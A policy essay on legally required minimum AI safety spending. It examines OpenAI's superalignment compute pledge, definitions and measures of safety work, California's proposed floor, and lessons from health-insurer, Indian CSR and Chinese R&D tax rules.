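In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

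Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI hadn't published how much compute it had secured, or said whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It also hadn't said whether the team would get an equal amount each year or most of it towards the end. Even someone with the company's records couldn't have proved after ten months that it would miss a four-year target.

The words "to date" were just as important, because they tied the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units a year, and that OpenAI had 1,000 units a year by 2026. A fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 20 units a year, or 2 percent of the 2026 total. If the pledge meant 20 units in total, spread evenly over four years, the team would get 5 units a year, or 0.5 percent of the 2026 total. Many people who heard "20 percent" probably imagined a fifth of the 2026 total, which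 would be 200 units a year.

In August 2024, Sam Altman described the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20 percent of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This wording dropped the 2023 date, which made the promise sound larger. But it also let OpenAI count all its safety work, so the company might have been able to keep the promise without giving alignment researchers any more chips.

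### Five activities under three definitions

People disagree about what counts as safety work, and the choice of definition can change a developer's total safety spending more than any plausible change in its conduct. A narrow definition might include only research that produces new knowledge about preventing catastrophes. A middle definition could include all work whose main purpose is to stop models from causing harm. A broad definition would also include work that makes models safer but is done mainly for commercial reasons.

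The table applies these definitions to an invented developer that spends $10 billion a year on research and development, including all five activities.

| Activity | Yearly cost | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | $100 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $200 million | Only the $50 million for designing new tests | Yes | Yes |
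| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | $250 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Securing model weights against theft | $300 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a model to follow instructions | $900 million | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **$1.75 billion** | **$150 million** | **$850 million** | **$1.75 billion** |
| **Share of research and development** | | **1.5%** | **8.5%** | **17.5%** |

Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest activity to classify. A model that ignores its instructions could be dangerous, and OpenAI presented its early work on this problem as alignment research, but the work also made a much better product. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, people preferred answers from a small model trained to follow instructions over answers from a model without that training that was more than 100 times larger. A developer would pay for that improvement even if it had no interest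 in safety, so counting it as safety spending makes the total a poor measure of what the developer spends beyond its commercial needs.

Refusal training has commercial value too, because a chatbot that helps criminals damages its developer's reputation. The middle definition counts it as safety spending because its main purpose is to prevent harm, but an evaluator may struggle to establish a project's main purpose. One training run might teach a model to refuse requests for weapons, write better code and sound friendlier. The developer could split the cost among these aims according to the number of training examples or the staff time for each, and get very different answers.

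Spending on securing model weights is hard to classify. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing the theft or sabotage of its models as one of four priorities, alongside alignment, policy and preventing misuse. A terrorist could use stolen weights to run a model without its safeguards, so security belongs in a measure of what prevents catastrophes. But security also protects a valuable business asset, and most of its cost may be for ordinary guards, passwords and encryption. The case for including policy work is even weaker, because the measure might then count lobbying as safety spending.

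A rule also has to classify work that improves both safety and capability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This is stricter than the rule Soni attributes to Anthropic, which counts work as capability when it serves both aims equally. A project that is 80 percent safety and 20 percent capability could count as safety under Anthropic's rule, but not under Dean and Larsen's.

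Dean and Larsen chose their rule to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they mainly want to stop companies from hiding capabilities work. Their remaining category, research with minimal effects on capabilities, might include work that doesn't make any model safer, such as a study of how customers use chatbots in different countries. A measure of safety spending would need a separate test of whether the work reduces risk.

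### Money, compute, staff and publications

Developers could report safety work in dollars, compute, staff time or published research. Suppose developer A has 100 safety researchers who cost $1 million each and uses $50 million of compute for safety work. Developer B has 20 researchers at the same cost and uses $200 million of compute. B spends more in total, $220 million against $150 million, and uses four times as much compute. But A has five times as many researchers and may well publish more, so neither is clearly doing more for safety.

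| Measure | What it misses | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Profits the developer gives up by waiting | A financial auditor for the total, and a technical evaluator for the classification |
| Compute | Staff time, and research that needs few chips | Cloud suppliers for the total, and an evaluator with access to logs for the uses |
| Staff | Research by AI agents, and the compute behind each researcher | An auditor with payroll and project records |
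| Publications | Secret work, and the cost of each project | Anyone, for work the developer has published |

Spending is the only measure that can combine salaries, computers and outside contracts, but it can rise without any extra work. If a developer pays its researchers partly in shares and the share price doubles, it may record much higher costs for new grants to the same people. Spending figures can also leave out an expensive precaution. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Such a delay could cost more than a large research team, but the lost revenue wouldn't appear in the accounts as spending.

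A compute measure is harder to inflate through staff pay, and a supplier's bills can confirm the total. It suits research that trains or tests large models. But Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute may understate the effort spent on it. An engineer who spends a month finding a flaw in the company's test environment might use almost no compute. Judging developers by compute alone could also encourage them to run larger experiments than they need.

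Staff time counts the engineer's month of work, but it is becoming less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Soni reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, none of which would appear in a headcount. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. If a developer's safety staff fell by half, figures like these could help show whether the developer had cut the work or given it to agents.

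Publications are the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect, because they need no access to the company. But they are a poor guide to spending, since one paper may take two people a month and another 50 people a year. Developers also have good reasons to keep some results secret. For example, publishing the details of a defence against theft could help a thief.

For a legal minimum, I would be wary of relying on any one of these.

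### Checking a compute figure

Dean and Larsen describe how a developer could produce a compute figure that an outsider can check. The developer would log every job on its computers, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code, the data and any agents involved. The developer would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then classify each job using both AI and human reviewers. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside the capabilities category. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

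Their invented example shows why the disclosure has to include the whole breakdown. Capabilities research takes 64 percent of all compute, and other research and safeguard classifiers take 4 percent each. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other research is about safety, the developer could truthfully report that safety takes 4 percent of its compute, 6 percent of its research compute, or, counting the classifiers as safety, 8 percent of its compute.

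The logs can't establish what a job was for, so a developer could relabel ordinary work as safety research. It could also run capabilities research on outside computers that don't appear in the logs, which would make safety's share of the logged research look larger. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method unreliable when a company is trying to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. That may be accurate enough for their purpose, since the slowdown in their example cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. But an error of 6 percentage points would be larger than the entire 4 percent that their example gives to other research.

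One proposal would first put disclosures of safety spending in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements. A chief executive who could face a lawsuit over the figure would have a reason to check it before signing. Financial auditors could check whether the total matches the company's bills, but they would need technical evaluators to judge whether a $50 million training run made a model safer or just easier to sell.

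## Writing a minimum safety spending rule

In the autumn of 2026, California state senator Josh Becker announced the Frontier AI Safety Act, which would set a minimum for large developers' safety spending. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, major developers would have to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly, and undergo independent verification.

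### Becker's bill

Becker called AI an "existential risk" and asked whether people would board an airplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison is a good argument for regulating AI but a weaker one for a minimum safety spending rule, which therefore needs its own justification. Passengers trust airplanes because a regulator tests them. Few would board an untested airplane just because its manufacturer had spent a tenth of its research money on safety.

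Becker had almost certainly not yet introduced the bill when KALW reported on it. KALW's headline describes a bill he was about to introduce, although the article reports that he had already introduced it. The legislature's session had ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and its members return on 7 December. Becker could announce a bill between sessions but could not introduce it until then.

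As of early December, Becker does not appear to have published a text or specified a percentage or penalty. His phrase "a percentage of their research" could mean money, computing power or staff. No developer or trade association appears to have taken a public position on the proposal. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law that requires yearly audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, so developers may object less to verification than to the percentage.

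Becker's bill will be one of several on AI safety. At a hearing on 27 October, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of AI safety bills once the legislature returned, as Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists the main recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November. They include no spending minimum, so legislators would have to add one.

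### Where one third came from

The best-known proposed percentage is one third. In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, in Oxfordshire, asked leading developers to commit at least that share of their AI research and development spending to safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research in at least the same proportion. In May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors, repeated the figure for large technology companies and public funders, and included work on "ethical use" as well as safety.

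These calls weren't independent, because Bengio and several others signed both. Neither includes a calculation that leads to one third. The *Science* article argues that safety research is lagging, and cites an estimate that it makes up only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications. It also describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, though a company that spent a third on safety could still spend twice as much on capabilities.

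The publication estimate is good evidence that spending a third on safety would be a very large change, but not that a third is the right amount. A round number is useful in an open letter meant to change priorities, but a legislature that fines companies for missing it has to explain why 15 percent would be too little and define which activities count as safety spending.

### Who has to comply

Becker's bill would apply to "major" developers. The simplest definition is California's existing one, which combines 10^26 training operations with $500 million of yearly revenue. Developers already know whether it covers them. But compute thresholds cover more models as training runs get larger. Mondaq's article on Illinois reports projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

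A research spending test suits a minimum safety spending rule better, because the state needs to know a developer's research spending anyway. Anthropic's proposed federal framework includes such a test as an alternative to its revenue test, according to Baker Botts. The FRONTIER Act also uses research spending. Its sponsors say in a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office that this spares smaller innovators from red tape.

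If the rule applies to all of a developer's research spending once it passes a threshold, the required safety spending jumps at that point. With a 10 percent floor and a $1 billion threshold, a developer that spends $999 million on research has no required safety spending, while one that spends $1.001 billion must spend about $100 million on safety. The law could avoid this jump by applying the percentage only to research spending above $1 billion. A developer that spends $1.2 billion on research would then have to spend $20 million on safety.

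A spending floor should combine the research of companies under common control but leave out that of large minority investors. Ball's draft federal statute treats two companies as affiliates if one controls 25 percent of the other's voting interests. That stops a developer from dividing its research among subsidiaries to lower its base. But Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, so if its stake carries ordinary votes, the same wording could add Microsoft's AI research to OpenAI's base.

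### Choosing the base

A spending floor set as a percentage of revenue would be the easiest to check, because auditors already examine revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to how much risky research a company does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose about 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold over the same period, from an estimated $1.20 billion to $5.93 billion. A floor of 5 percent of revenue would have equalled 4.8 percent of that compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 13.7 percent in the first half of 2026. A start-up with no sales would not have to spend anything on safety, however dangerous its research, and Google's minimum would rise with its search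 advertising revenue unless the law counted only AI revenue.

Research and development expense is tied to the activity that creates the risk, and it includes salaries as well as computers. Ball's draft shows how a statute might define it. He counts spending recognised under US accounting rules that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, including data, staff and contractors, and excludes some general overhead. Under his wording, each project would be included or excluded as a whole. If 51 percent of a $400 million project concerned frontier AI, the whole $400 million might count, but at 49 percent none of it would. A spending floor would be fairer if it counted only the share of each project's cost that concerned frontier AI.

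Accounting rules can also lead two developers that run the same experiments to report different research expenses in the same year. A developer that rents its computers records the rent as it uses them, while one that buys them spreads the cost over several years.

Pay can distort the figure further. According to an estimate in L.A. Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), nearly 600 Anthropic employees each made more than $100 million from stock options when the company listed its shares on 19 November. Most of that gain won't appear as an expense, because companies generally record options at their value on the grant date. But if the share price is high, new grants to a few safety researchers could make up much of the required minimum. The law could exclude share awards from both the base and the safety total, or limit how much of each person's pay counts.

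Basing the floor on research compute avoids the problem of pay. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its computers as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them between research and customers. If a developer recorded $1 billion of experiments as computing for customers, a 10 percent floor would require $100 million less safety spending.

Research expense is probably the best of these bases because it covers both people and computers, and an auditor can check the total against the company's accounts. Developers should also report safety's share of research compute. If safety's share of expense rose while its share of compute and the number of safety researchers stayed the same, the developer might only have raised salaries.

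### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The table shows what two floors would have required of Anthropic from January to June 2026.

| Base | Amount | 10 percent floor | One-third floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $1.63 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Research and development expense | $9.7 billion | $0.97 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | $0.59 billion | $1.98 billion |

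The last base is a press estimate. Tom's Hardware took Anthropic's $8.95 billion of compute and subtracted $2.38 billion for serving customers and up to $640 million for free access to Claude. The remainder includes any use of Claude by Anthropic's own staff, so some of it isn't research.

Anthropic reported that it used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety. At that rate, it would have spent about $356 million on safety compute in the half-year, $237 million below the 10 percent floor and $1.62 billion below the one-third floor. But the 6 percent figure covers a single week after the half-year ended and excludes some safeguards, so the true shortfall could be smaller.

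Those shortfalls assume that Anthropic would move compute from other research to safety. If it bought more compute instead, it would need more than $237 million, because the new spending would also enlarge the base. If *C* is all other research and *f* is the floor, safety spending *S* must satisfy:

*S ≥ C × f / (1 − f)*

A developer would have to spend 11 cents on safety for every dollar of other research under a 10 percent minimum, and 50 cents under a one-third minimum. Anthropic would have had to add about $264 million of safety compute to reach 10 percent without cutting other research, and $2.4 billion to reach one third. A developer could also comply by cutting capabilities research and leaving its safety work unchanged. Supporters of slower AI development might welcome that, but it wouldn't produce any additional safety research.

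The cost could be much higher than these figures if compute is scarce. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. If it took $264 million of compute from paying customers, and could have sold all of it at the average price, it would lose about $1.8 billion in sales. But Anthropic would more likely take the compute from its least promising experiments, which would cost far less.

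It is unclear whether Anthropic already meets a 10 percent floor on research expense. If the whole $5.93 billion is part of the $9.7 billion, the other $3.77 billion would be mostly salaries, data and contractors. Anthropic would meet the floor if about 16 percent of that remainder went to safety, which is possible for a company that employs many safety researchers. So the same safety spending might meet the floor with one base and miss it with another.

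### What counts as safety

A minimum safety spending rule needs one definition of safety for every developer. California's SB 53 and the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) on Representative Trahan's website define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. A narrow rule could count only research whose main purpose is to reduce that risk. Courts and regulators will have to interpret the term "catastrophic risk" anyway, and a developer would find it hard to count ordinary product improvements as safety spending.

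A narrow definition of safety spending would exclude research on how chatbots affect suicidal teenagers, even though those effects have led to more lawsuits than any catastrophe. If the definition counted only new research, a developer might also neglect the security of its model weights. A broader definition would include both, but developers would relabel more of their other spending as safety spending.

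Legislators have to define safety spending before they can choose a minimum percentage. In the previous section's example, a developer with a $10 billion research budget spends 1.5, 8.5 or 17.5 percent of it on safety, depending on how broadly the law defines safety spending. A 10 percent floor would require that developer to spend another $850 million on safety under the narrow definition and another $150 million under the middle one. It would have no effect under the broad definition. If legislators negotiate the percentage first and leave the definition to an agency, the agency could choose a definition so broad that the floor has no effect.

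The most workable rule would list eligible activities, let an agency update the list each year, and exclude anything the developer needs mainly to sell its product. For projects with both safety and commercial purposes, the law could count only the extra cost of the safety part. If a training run would cost $80 million without safety tests and $95 million with them, the developer would count $15 million toward the minimum.

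### Setting the percentage

In principle, legislators should raise the minimum until another dollar of safety research prevents less than a dollar of harm, after allowing for the research it displaces. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and, with no safety work, has a 0.3 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. Its expected harm is then $3 billion a year. Each 5 percentage points of the budget it moves to safety takes $500 million from other research and halves the remaining chance of a catastrophe.

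The first 5 percentage points prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm and the next 5 prevent $750 million. A third 5-point increase would prevent only $375 million, less than it costs, so the best floor is 10 percent. If the catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, the same calculation gives a floor of 25 percent. If the harm exceeded $20 trillion, the best floor would be roughly one third.

One third is therefore defensible for someone who thinks AI could kill a substantial part of humanity, but excessive for someone who expects nothing worse than a very bad cyberattack. The result also depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If the research mostly fails, even a low minimum wastes money.

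Starting with a low floor would give developers time to hire and train safety researchers. At the rate of early 2026, a third of Anthropic's research expense would be about $6.5 billion a year. If half of that went to researchers who cost $1 million a year each, Anthropic alone would need more than 3,000 of them. A sudden floor at that level would probably raise the pay of existing safety researchers and lead developers to reassign other staff who lack the training. The law could set the floor at 5 percent and raise it to 10 percent over three years, with later increases depending on what the first reports show. A 5 percent floor might not affect Anthropic, but it would bind any competitor that spends much less.

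### The averaging period

Large training runs make a developer's safety spending uneven over the year as a share of its research spending. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on research in each of the first three quarters and $5 billion in the fourth, when it trains a new model. It spends $250 million on safety every quarter. If the rule requires safety spending to equal at least 10 percent of research spending each quarter, the developer complies for three quarters and falls $250 million short in the fourth. If the rule applies the same percentage to the whole year, the developer falls $100 million short.

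The yearly test is fairer, and it fits the accounting year. A three-year average would even out spending more, but it would let a developer release a dangerous model now and promise to do the safety work later. OpenAI's four-year compute pledge had the same weakness. One compromise is a yearly test that lets developers carry some extra spending forward but doesn't let them count spending planned for future years.

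The base should also come from the same year as the safety spending, because research compute can grow quickly. Ten percent of Anthropic's research compute for the first half of 2025 would have been only 2 percent of the total a year later. Using last year's base would let developers know the required amount in advance, but with a current base they could make quarterly estimates and settle any difference after the year ends, as companies already do with income tax.

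### Research outside the company

Letting developers count grants to universities and non-profits towards the minimum would help researchers who can publish freely and criticise the company, and would spread methods that every developer can use. But outsiders often can't study unreleased models, and a developer might choose grantees who avoid awkward questions. The law could require developers to spend at least a fifth of the minimum on outside research, and let such research count for no more than half of it. An independent panel could choose the grantees.

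Developers should count gifts of computing or model access at cost. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, so giving researchers access to Claude worth $100 million at list price might cost it only about $15 million. Counting the list price would let a developer meet a large part of its required minimum while spending very little.

### Verification

Becker's bill would require independent verification, and California is already building a system for licensing and registering evaluators. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track the two laws behind that system.

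The evaluator who judges whether projects count as safety work can review a random sample instead of every project. Suppose a developer must spend $850 million and reports $900 million. The evaluator examines a random $90 million of the claimed projects and rejects $9 million. If the law applies the same 10 percent reduction to the whole claim, only $810 million counts and the developer is $40 million short. The risk of such a reduction gives developers a reason to leave doubtful projects out of their claims. The law could also let developers ask in advance whether an expensive project will count, so that they don't discover a large shortfall after spending the money.

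Milad Pira, a California State University professor, told KERO that independence depends on whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences and "is not about who writes the check" (*California creates independent AI auditors*). An evaluator that rejects $90 million of its client's claim risks losing next year's contract. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that the state should assign the evaluator.

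### The penalty

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026) would be too small to enforce a spending floor. A developer with a $237 million shortfall would save $236 million by paying the fine instead.

The penalty should grow with the shortfall. If it equals the shortfall, developers can choose between doing safety research and paying the state the same sum. If it is 125 percent of the shortfall, the developer in this example would owe about $296 million and would save money by complying. A company that missed the floor by accident could have a year to make up the difference before paying. The state could spend the money on independent safety research to replace some of the missing work.

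False reports need a separate penalty, heavier than the one for a shortfall. Otherwise a developer that fell short might claim to have met the floor, knowing that if the evaluator caught the lie, it would owe only what an honest developer with the same shortfall would pay. Requiring a senior executive to certify the report would also help.

### The case for a floor

A spending floor binds every large developer at the same time, so none gains an advantage by spending less than the minimum. In *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the state legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois call for a similar constraint on speed, an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up. Unlike a statute, such a pact would bind only the companies that signed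 it.

The same percentage burdens some companies more than others, though. A company that already spends 14 percent has nothing to change, while one that spends 4 percent has to reorganise its research. This gives careful developers a reason to support a floor and others a reason to oppose it.

A floor is also simpler than the other tools. The state doesn't have to estimate the danger of each model, as it would for a tax on risk, or wait for an accident, as a court must. The required spending grows automatically with the developer's research. A floor would also give researchers outside the companies more reason to train for safety work, because demand for it would no longer depend on each developer's goodwill.

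When Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei said that avoiding the risks "depends on the choices made by the people building AI". Public shareholders will now have opinions about those choices too. If they question a safety budget, a manager who wants to protect it could cite the legal minimum.

The strongest objection is that a floor regulates effort rather than results. A developer could spend 10 percent on mediocre projects and still release a dangerous model, while one with an excellent safety team might need only 7 percent. Companies already spending more than the floor might also cut back to it. The next section covers experience with spending minimums in other industries, which helps show how common these responses are.

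### Legal objections to compelled spending

Developers could argue that a spending floor takes their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The closest Supreme Court case is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), about a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care decades after it had left the coal business. The Court struck down the law as applied to that company. Four of the five justices in the majority called it a taking, and the fifth thought it violated due process. A spending floor is much easier to defend, because it would apply only to future research and the developer would keep whatever its money produced. Courts also usually uphold ordinary economic regulation if it has a rational purpose.

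Requiring developers to fund outside researchers raises a free speech problem. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't make a mushroom grower pay for advertising it disagreed with. A developer might object in the same way to funding scientists who publish criticism of its products. Letting it do the research itself instead would weaken the objection. So would paying for outside research through a government fund, since companies generally can't refuse to pay a tax because they dislike how the government spends it.

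Developers could also challenge a public reporting requirement in court. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Reporting safety spending in dollars, using the statute's own definition, is more factual, but developers could still argue that the state was forcing them to endorse a disputed view of what safety means. It would help if each report stated that the legislature chose the categories.

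California would also have to justify regulating research that a company does in London or Texas. It could make the spending floor a condition of offering frontier models in the state, although a court might find the effect on other states excessive. Congress could pass its own rule, which could settle all of these questions or override the state law.

### Levies, tax credits and disclosure

Three substitutes aim at the same underinvestment.

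Under a levy, developers would pay a share of their research expense into an independent fund, which would choose the projects. If five developers each had the research expense that Anthropic reported in early 2026, about $19.4 billion a year, a 3 percent levy would raise $2.9 billion a year. Developers couldn't relabel product work as safety, because they wouldn't control the money. The fund could support research that would benefit everyone even if no one could profit from it.

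But the fund's researchers would need access to frontier models, which the law would have to guarantee. Developers might also cut their own safety work. If a company that spends 6 percent on safety pays the 3 percent levy and cuts its own work to 3 percent, total spending stays the same but fewer people inside the company are looking for problems. A state levy would also face legal limits. California's constitution requires two-thirds of each house to approve a new tax, and the levy would probably count as one. Federal law allows a state to tax only a fair share of a company's interstate business. If California could tax 40 percent of the base, the levy would raise about $1.2 billion.

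A tax credit would pay developers to spend more on safety. If the government returned 20 percent of safety spending, and this persuaded a developer to increase it from $356 million to $593 million, the credit would cost taxpayers $119 million, or 50 cents for each new dollar of research. Limiting the credit to the increase would cut the cost to $47 million. Developers would support a credit more readily than a floor, and it raises few constitutional questions. But a company that prefers to spend nothing on safety can ignore it. A developer with an operating loss, such as Anthropic in early 2026, might owe too little tax to use the credit unless the government paid it in cash. Relabelling other spending as safety would also become more profitable, because every mislabelled dollar would earn 20 cents, while under a floor a developer gains nothing from false claims once it has met the minimum.

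Disclosure alone would leave the amount to each developer, so one that expects no reaction from its customers could report spending 1 percent on safety and not raise it. Wiblin notes that California's November plan would already have companies report each quarter how they divide their computing power, so a line for safety would add little work. Published figures could let employees, customers and investors compare developers for the first time, and would show legislators where to set a floor. But the comparison is useful only if every company applies the same definition.

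| Tool | Who pays? | Who chooses the research? | Does it bind a reluctant developer? | Main way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Developers | Mostly developers | Yes | Relabel product work |
| Levy | Developers | An independent fund | It must pay, but need not do any safety work | Shrink the base, or cut its own safety work |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers | Developers | No | Relabel product work |
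| Disclosure | Developers, for the reporting | Developers | Only to report | Publish a misleading figure |

Legislators could adopt a 5 percent floor together with the reporting duty and let the state raise it as the evidence comes in. If there were plenty of time, the cautious course would be to start with disclosure and set the floor after seeing two years of figures. But a law that California passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, so two full years of figures would not exist until early 2030. Wiblin thinks AI systems might begin doing essentially all the work of designing their successors as early as the summer of 2027. Even if he is wrong by two years, a floor set in 2030 would come too late.

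## Whether spending floors change behaviour

No government has tried a spending floor for AI safety, so the nearest evidence comes from other industries. US health insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care, and large Indian companies must spend part of their profit on social causes. Chinese companies pay less tax if their research spending passes a set share of sales. Companies responded to all three rules, though often in ways that legislators had not wanted.

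### US health insurers

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims, or 85 percent for policies sold to large employers. An insurer that collects $100 and pays $79 in claims must return $1 to its customers. The rule was meant to lower premiums by limiting what insurers could keep for administration and profit.

The spending floor also gave insurers less reason to hold down medical costs. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million and pays $80 million in claims, exactly the required minimum. If it then spends $1 million negotiating with hospitals and cuts its claims to $75 million, it must return the whole $5 million saving to customers and ends up $1 million worse off.

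*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) compared insurers that were below the minimum ratio of claims to premiums before the law with insurers that already met it. Among insurers selling policies to individuals, the ratio rose by about 7 percentage points more in the first group, close to that group's average shortfall of 8 points. These insurers reached the minimum mostly by paying more in claims. The law raised their claims per customer by about 5 percent in the first year and 11 percent by 2013, while premiums hardly changed.

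Cicala and colleagues could not tell how much of the extra money bought better coverage and how much went to higher prices for the same care. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the money probably reduced patients' out-of-pocket costs.

Relabelling explains little of the increase. Insurers could count programmes to improve the quality of care as medical spending, but these cost only about 1 percent of premiums. Most of the money an insurer counts as medical spending goes to outside doctors and hospitals, so the insurer can't easily invent it.

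A developer below a safety floor would probably also raise its reported spending quickly, by about the amount it was short. Higher spending was a disappointing result for a rule meant to make insurance cheaper, but it is the immediate purpose of a safety floor. However, developers might pay more for the same research. Suppose a developer that must spend $1 billion on safety finds a way to run a $100 million test for $60 million. It has to spend the $40 million it saves on other eligible safety expenses. A developer that cares about safety will use the money well, but one that doesn't may find it easiest to give its safety staff a raise.

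Most safety spending also stays inside the developer, so there is no equivalent of a hospital bill to check. Grants to outside researchers come closest to medical claims and should be the easiest spending to verify.

### Large Indian companies

India's Companies Act of 2013 required companies above a certain size to spend 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on causes such as education and health, or explain why they hadn't. The requirement took effect in the financial year ending in March 2015. It covered most of these companies because their yearly profit exceeded 50 million rupees, then about $770,000.

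*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) found that the share of covered companies reporting any such spending rose by about 33 percentage points relative to companies the law didn't cover. Part of this rise may be better reporting, because many companies had not reported their spending before the law and the paper counted missing figures as zero. The paper had more reliable figures for 55 of the country's 100 largest companies, which had to disclose their spending a year early.

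| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 | Total, 2015 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 2 percent | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
| 2 percent or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

The ten most generous companies cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40 percent of the increase by the other 45. After the law took effect, an unusually large number of companies spent almost exactly 2 percent.

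Ten companies are a small sample, and companies that spend unusually large amounts in one year often spend less the next anyway. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this explanation on companies that had initially spent between 1 and 2 percent. The typical company in the sample spent about 1 percent, so a drift back towards normal should have lowered these companies' spending, but it rose. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but there was no comparison group because all the largest companies were subject to the law.

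One possible reason for the cuts is that giving no longer made a company stand out. Giving 4 percent was unusual when most companies gave little, but after the law a company would have had to give more than that to be as distinctive. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* quotes an executive at a large Indian conglomerate who said that giving used to build its reputation but "now it's just about legal compliance".

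Letting companies explain a shortfall instead of spending the money also weakened the rule. Of 53 large companies with usable data, only about a third spent the full 2 percent, and nearly all the others gave an explanation, such as the difficulty of finding worthy causes in time. In *Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India*, Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski studied 39,736 companies and found that the Act had failed to reach its 2 percent goal. A safety spending floor should work better if the penalty for missing it is larger than the shortfall.

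Cutbacks by companies already spending more than the floor could do more damage in AI because there are so few developers. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion a year on research. One devotes 14 percent to safety and the others 4 percent, for a total of $3 billion. If a 5 percent floor raised the other four to 5 percent and the first stayed at 14 percent, the total would be $3.4 billion. But the Indian companies that had been spending more than the legal minimum moved about 70 percent of the way down to it. If the first developer did the same, it would drop to about 7.6 percent and the total would fall to $2.8 billion, below the original $3 billion. A 10 percent floor would raise the total to about $5.1 billion even with the same behaviour. A low initial floor could therefore reduce total safety spending, and legislators who start at 5 percent should move to 10 percent soon.

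AI developers may cut their spending less than the large Indian companies did, because safety research can prevent accidents that would hurt the developer itself, whereas charity gave most Indian companies little apart from goodwill. Publishing each developer's figure might also discourage cuts, but the large Indian companies cut back even though they had to disclose their spending.

### Chinese research tax cuts

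Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that lowers a company's tax rate once its research spending passes a set share of sales. The full cut applies as soon as the company crosses the threshold. If the threshold were 3 percent and the tax rate fell from 25 to 15 percent, a company with $1 billion of sales and $100 million of profit would save about $10 million in tax by raising its research spending from $29 million to $30 million. The extra $1 million would pay for itself even if the research were useless, and the company could save even more by relabelling $1 million of office costs as research.

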